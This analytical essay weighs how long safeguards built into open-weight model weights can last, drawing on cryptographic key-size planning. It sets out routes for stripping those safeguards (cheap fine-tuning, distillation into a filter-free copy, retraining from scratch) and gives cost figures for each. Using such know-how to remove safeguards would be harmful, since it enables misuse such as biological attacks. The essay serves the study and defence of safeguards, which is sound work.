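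The proof concerns specially built programs and does not show that every program is impossible to protect. The same paper defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2013 Sanjam Garg and five colleagues proposed the first candidate for obfuscating any program this way, but its security depended on new and poorly understood assumptions, and other cryptographers broke several proposals of this type. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure if four better-established assumptions hold, and later work reduced the number to three. One of the three concerns elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer would break that assumption.

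Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore has a reduction to problems that people have studied for years, which weight safeguards lack. But the known constructions are far too slow for a program the size of a language model, and there are other difficulties.

The weaker guarantee may not protect a filter. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that a program obfuscated this way reveals no more than any other program of similar size that behaves the same way. If a version of the model and filter exists that nobody can take apart, the obfuscated version is at least as hard to take apart. Otherwise, obfuscation adds nothing. Nobody knows whether such a version exists for language models.

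Hiding how a program works also does not stop people from learning from its answers. The holder could ask the obfuscated model many harmless questions, train an ordinary model on the replies, and then modify that second model as freely as any open weights. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but it would have no filter. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not address this kind of copying either.

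An obfuscated model would also lose much of what people value in open weights, because researchers could not look inside it and honest users could not adapt it in the usual way. It would be more like a hosted service running on the user's own computer, except that the operator could not watch for abuse or correct mistakes.

### Is a hard problem missing, or impossible?

A longer cipher key can make an attacker's work far greater than the user's. Safeguards in model weights can't do the same, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can ignore the released model and train a new one without the safeguard. Such an attacker therefore never needs more resources to get around the safeguard than to train a comparable model, which the developer has already done. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with those resources for this reason.

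The safeguards demonstrated so far are still well below that ceiling. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with 305 million, about 1,800 times fewer. A safeguard that reliably forced attackers to spend even a tenth of the original training cost would be far stronger than any that researchers have demonstrated.

Nobody has stated a hardness assumption that would guarantee a safeguard inside the weights, or proved that no such assumption can exist. The limit that Rosati and colleagues found applies to methods that slow down training while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged, not to a model that never learned the dangerous material. The 2001 result rules out one strong kind of obfuscation as a general method, but cryptographers later achieved a weaker kind that many had thought hopeless.

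Filtering the training data seems the most natural place to look for a hard problem, because the attacker has to recover something that may be absent from the model. To turn this into an assumption that others could attack, somebody would have to specify exactly which facts are missing and show that a model cannot infer them from what remains. That is difficult in biology, where dangerous knowledge is often ordinary knowledge combined in a particular way. The assumption would also have to limit what the attacker can obtain elsewhere, because someone who already has the missing documents can train the model on them, and no theorem sets a minimum time for that training.

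## How long protection lasts when it cannot be renewed

Computing gets cheaper, so a protection that relies on attacks being expensive gets weaker every year, even if nobody finds a better attack. Cryptographers allow for this when they choose key sizes. A safeguard in released weights has a much shorter lifetime by the same calculation, and the developer can't extend it with an update.

### How quickly a key wears out

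Suppose a key has 30 more bits than an attacker can afford to search today, so finding it would take about a billion times as much computing power. If hardware gets cheaper and the same budget buys 1.4 times as many guesses each year, the attacker gains log₂(1.4), or about 0.485 bits, a year. The 30 spare bits then last 30 ÷ 0.485, or about 62 years.

Hardware may be improving slightly faster than that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, the 30 bits last 52 years.

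Cryptographers were already publishing estimates like this in the 1990s. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems that had to protect data for 20 years. The extra 15 bits allowed for two decades of faster hardware. *Determining Strengths For Public Keys Used For Exchanging Symmetric Keys* (Orman and Hoffman, 2004) advised adding about two-thirds of a bit to the 90 for each year since 1996.

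In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications* (1999), Lenstra and Verheul tabulated minimum key sizes for each year up to 2040. They assumed that the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard was adequate for business until 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. At those two growth rates, the key length an attacker can break increases by about 0.77 bits a year. The table recommends at least 90 bits for 2026, and by the same rule a 128-bit key would be adequate until the mid-2070s.

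Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key slows encryption only slightly. If attacks erode half a bit of security a year, the extra 128 bits of margin would last more than 250 years.

### Why cryptographers also plan to migrate

These lifetimes assume that the attacker can only guess. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system much less secure than people expected.

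In "Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes", Lenstra and Verheul tried to allow for better attacks on RSA by assuming that new methods would halve the work of breaking a key every 18 months, on top of hardware gains. Their table therefore recommends slightly more than 1024 bits for 2002 and slightly more than 2048 for 2023. These recommendations were cautious, since nobody has publicly factored even a 1024-bit RSA key.

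Other forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Robert Silverman argued that nobody would factor a 1024-bit RSA number until about 2037, because the work needed more memory and machines than the world was likely to have. But in August 2003 a design appeared for TWIRL, a special-purpose machine. According to Orman and Hoffman, a $10 million version might do the longest stage of factoring a 1024-bit number in a year. TWIRL substantially changed the estimates, although it was only a design.

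HAWK-256 lost 26 bits of security in a single announcement. Cheaper hardware would have taken more than 50 years to cause the same loss. A large security margin does not protect against such a surprise, so cryptographers choose a generous key size and also prepare to replace the algorithm.

### The same calculation for weights

The 2026 essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* similarly estimates that removing the best published safeguard for open-weight models, the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, costs about $200 for a model with roughly 7 billion weights.

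That figure is rough. It is the cost of the 10,000-step attack that the filtered model withstood, so complete removal might cost more. But Rosati and colleagues restored much of the model's test score in 126 steps, which would cost under $3 if each step cost as much as one in the original attack.

An attacker has no reason to spend more on removing the protection than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. The real limit may be lower, according to the essay, because much of the material used to train a general model is irrelevant to the attacker's purpose.

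The essay's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights trained on the DNA of more than 128,000 species. It predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text, and in September 2025 researchers used it to design a virus that infects bacteria. The essay estimates that Evo 2 cost about $10 million to train, and considers two rates at which such costs might fall. Cheaper hardware alone would divide the cost by 1.4 each year. If better training methods also cut the computing required by a factor of three each year, the cost would be divided by 4.2 each year.

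The time until a cost falls to an attacker's budget is

log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly factor).

If the cost of training falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost $10,000 in about 4.8 years (log 1,000 ÷ log 4.2). The essay says about six years, but the cost would already be about $7,700 after five. If only hardware got cheaper, it would take 20.5 years.

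To keep the cost of removing a safeguard above $10,000 for three years, the same formula requires a cost today of $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, if the cost falls at the slow rate. At the fast rate, the required cost is $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000. The $200 estimate is about 140 times too low for the slow rate and 3,700 times too low for the fast one.

The ceiling makes the comparison with cryptography especially unfavourable. A $10 million training cost is 1,000 times the budget of a $10,000 attacker, or a margin of ten bits. The 30 spare bits in the earlier example would require a model that cost more than $10 trillion to train.

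### Does removal get cheaper as fast as training?

The essay applies the same two rates to training a model and to removing a model's safeguards, but the faster rate fits training better. Running a fixed number of fine-tuning steps on an existing model will take about as much computation in 2029 as in 2026. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost, but better methods of training new models help attackers only if they also reduce the number of fine-tuning steps. Attackers do find more efficient ways to remove safeguards, but nobody has established a yearly rate for this improvement.

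Suppose the cost of removing a safeguard falls by a factor of 1.4 each year, and the cost of training a model falls by a factor of 4.2. A safeguard that costs $27,000 to remove today would keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years. Training an Evo 2 equivalent from scratch would then still cost about $135,000, well beyond the attacker's budget. But after 4.8 years the attacker could afford to train a new model, so even a stronger safeguard in the old one would not stop them.

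This is easier to meet than the $740,000 requirement, but it still calls for a safeguard more than a hundred times better than the $200 one. It also assumes that nobody discovers a much better attack, which is risky because longer or slightly altered attacks have defeated most published defences.

### How fast training costs fall

GPT-2 provides one of the few direct comparisons of training costs over time. OpenAI trained this language model in 2019 for about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who can now train a model with a higher test score in about three hours for $73. Hardware and software improvements together cut the cost by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year.

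Estimates for more capable models are often higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software, including better training data, cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 per year for models released from 2023 to 2025, and forecasts about 20 over the following year.

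| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Time for $10 million to fall to $10,000 | Starting cost needed to stay above $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Hardware alone | 20.5 years | $27,000 |
| 2.5 times | GPT-2 | 7.5 years | $156,000 |
| 4.2 times | Hardware, and software improving 3 times a year | 4.8 years | $740,000 |
| 14 times | Hardware, and software improving 10 times a year | 2.6 years | $27 million |

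In the last row, the starting cost needed for three years of protection is more than Evo 2 cost to train. If that row's rate is right, no safeguard in a model that cost $10 million to train can keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years.

The estimates differ so much partly because researchers have little data. A common method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least computing, and measure how quickly that amount fell. Companies often don't publish how much computing they used, so a few models can determine the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless calculation could produce a rate of 5^12, or about 244 million times a year, which is what a fivefold saving in one month would give if projected over twelve. Companies can also tune models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

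A reader of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the MIRI post on the forum LessWrong, found it plausible that the cost of reaching given test scores falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, though they thought the estimate might be slightly high. They also thought it overstated progress in the underlying methods.

There is also evidence that small developers have gained much less than large ones. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, even after adding estimates for innovations they hadn't tested.

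They attribute most of the rest to improvements that pay off more as models grow. The most important was the change from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at reaching a fairly easy target and 29 times more efficient at reaching a harder one. If this pattern holds, an attacker training a small model benefits less from new methods than a large company does.

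This is good evidence against applying one rate to every model, but it doesn't establish a slow rate for attackers. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated their results to about 100,000 times as much computing. They also didn't measure the effects of better training data or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Attackers can use distillation too, and an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing.

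Hardware prices also change unevenly. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips arrived. Those figures are based on purchase prices, but many attackers would rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that demand had pushed the rental price of Nvidia's H100 processor up by 40%. Attack costs can therefore rise for months, which helps defenders a little, but developers cannot rely on a shortage when they plan.

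The rate of 4.2 is a reasonable middle case, but several estimates are much higher, so it isn't a safe assumption for a developer who can't correct the mistake. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrict dangerous AI, considers what would happen if progress continued until a single consumer graphics processor could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on computing would then probably stop working, as would any safeguard that depends on the cost of training.

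### How protection changes with model size

The $200 estimate applies to a model of about 7 billion weights, and the largest models are more than a hundred times bigger. The essay uses a power law to explore what this might mean:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

Here N₀ is the size of a model whose removal cost, C₀, is known, and N is the size of the model in question. The exponent k determines how quickly the cost rises with size. If k is 1, removal costs ten times as much for a model ten times as large. If k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much, and if k is ½, about three times as much.

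A value of 1 would make sense if larger models needed the same number of steps, because the calculation per step is roughly proportional to the number of weights. A safeguard that cost $200 to remove at 7 billion weights would then cost $2,000 at 70 billion. The model would need about 960 billion weights for removal to cost the $27,000 required at the slow rate, and about 26 trillion for it to cost $740,000.

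Smaller models could meet the three-year target only if removal cost grew faster than size. At 70 billion weights, k would have to be about 2.1 for the slow rate and 3.6 for the fast one. At 700 billion, the values are 1.1 and 1.8.

According to the essay, nobody has published a measurement of k for any weight safeguard. There are reasons to fear that k is less than 1. Larger models generally learn more from each example, so an attacker might need fewer steps. Larger models are also better at drawing conclusions from related facts, so they might reconstruct what a developer had filtered out. Researchers could test this by applying the same filter and the same attack to models of several sizes, but training the larger ones would be expensive.

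If k turns out to be large, the essay suggests concentrating on big models. Safeguards in big models can also give more protection, because an attacker never has to spend more on removing a safeguard than on retraining the model without it, and big models cost more to train. If anyone can retrain a model for $73, getting around its safeguard never has to cost more than $73.

### From test scores to real attacks

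All these figures give a price for removal as if it happened all at once. In practice an attacker recovers a capability gradually, and a score on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to when the model becomes useful for causing harm. A model might regain its score and still be unable to guide anyone through laboratory work, in which case $200 understates the cost of obtaining a dangerous model. But an attacker may need help with only one step of a plan, which the model might be able to give long before its overall score recovers.

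Computing is also only one of an attacker's expenses. According to the essay, the cost of laboratory work and materials may exclude people with small budgets more effectively than the safeguard does. Those who can pay for a laboratory are unlikely to be deterred by another $10,000.

Some people today lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, but AI systems are getting better at that kind of engineering. The essay calls this barrier fragile because AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research. The attack on HAWK came from a researcher who didn't specialise in lattices and worked with a language model. An attacker with similar help at fine-tuning would mainly need to pay for computing. An attacker without that help may still be able to use a copy that someone else has already published with the safeguards removed.

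### When the need for protection ends

A safeguard on an open-weight model has to last only as long as it is needed, just as encryption has to last only as long as the data must stay secret. That need could end because an equally capable model without a safeguard becomes available, or because other defences have made the misuse much harder.

The required period can be much shorter if a developer expects someone else to publish an equally capable, unprotected model soon. In November 2025 Casper described open-weight models as only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the developer expects such an unprotected model in six months, then at the fast rate its own safeguard needs to cost only about $20,000 to remove today, instead of the $740,000 required for three years. That is a much easier target, though still about a hundred times the $200 estimate.

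The argument is sound for one developer's safeguard but less reassuring about the danger, because attackers can use the rival model once it arrives. The least careful developer then determines when protection ends for everybody. As with marginal risk, if all developers reason this way, their prediction of a short period becomes self-fulfilling.

The case for a temporary safeguard is stronger if other defences will be ready in time. The essay concludes that safeguards in weights are best seen as a way to gain time to prepare those defences. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours controls on the physical steps of a biological attack, such as DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and restricted materials. It argues that these controls depend much less on how well model safeguards work.

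A DNA synthesis company can change its screening rules after a new threat appears, but a model's developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. A safeguard that lasts three years could therefore be valuable if companies and governments use the time to introduce good screening, but otherwise it only postpones the problem.

For abusive images made at home, there is no comparable defence to wait for.

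### Choosing the margin before release

A developer that can't renew a safeguard has to build in enough margin at release to last the safeguard's whole lifetime. Blaze and colleagues did this for encryption keys by adding 15 bits to cover 20 years. For weights, each added bit means doubling the effort needed to remove the safeguard, and the ceiling limits how many times a developer can do that. If the required effort is above the ceiling, the developer has to accept a shorter period or justify the release on other grounds.

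The required margin depends on how long protection must last and on the attacker's budget, so a claim about a safeguard should state both, as Lenstra and Verheul did for cryptographic keys. For 2026, their table pairs a 90-bit key with a budget of $841 million for equipment that could find the key in one day. Readers who expect richer attackers, or who need protection for longer, can tell that they need a larger key.

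Claims about weight safeguards often state how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, but readers can't tell from that number who could afford the attack or how long the protection will last. A more useful claim would be that an attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing can't raise a model's score on a specified test above a specified level before the end of 2029. The developer would also need to state how fast it expects computing costs to fall and what training data it assumes the attacker has.

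To support such a claim, researchers have to test the safeguard against the computing that $10,000 will buy at the end of the period. For a three-year claim, that attack would cost about $27,000 today at the slow rate and about $740,000 at the fast one. The 10,000-step test of filtered data cost around $200. Larger tests would be expensive, but would cost much less than training a frontier model.

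Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Nicholas Carlini and others to double the length of an attack and check whether it becomes more successful, since few real attackers can run 100 training steps but not 1,000. If the model is still becoming more dangerous when the test ends, the developer shouldn't claim protection against anyone who can train for longer than the testers did.

Even a well-tested claim can fail early, because somebody may find an easier attack the week after release. The developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded, but it can withdraw the claim so that DNA companies and others who were counting on three years know they have less time.
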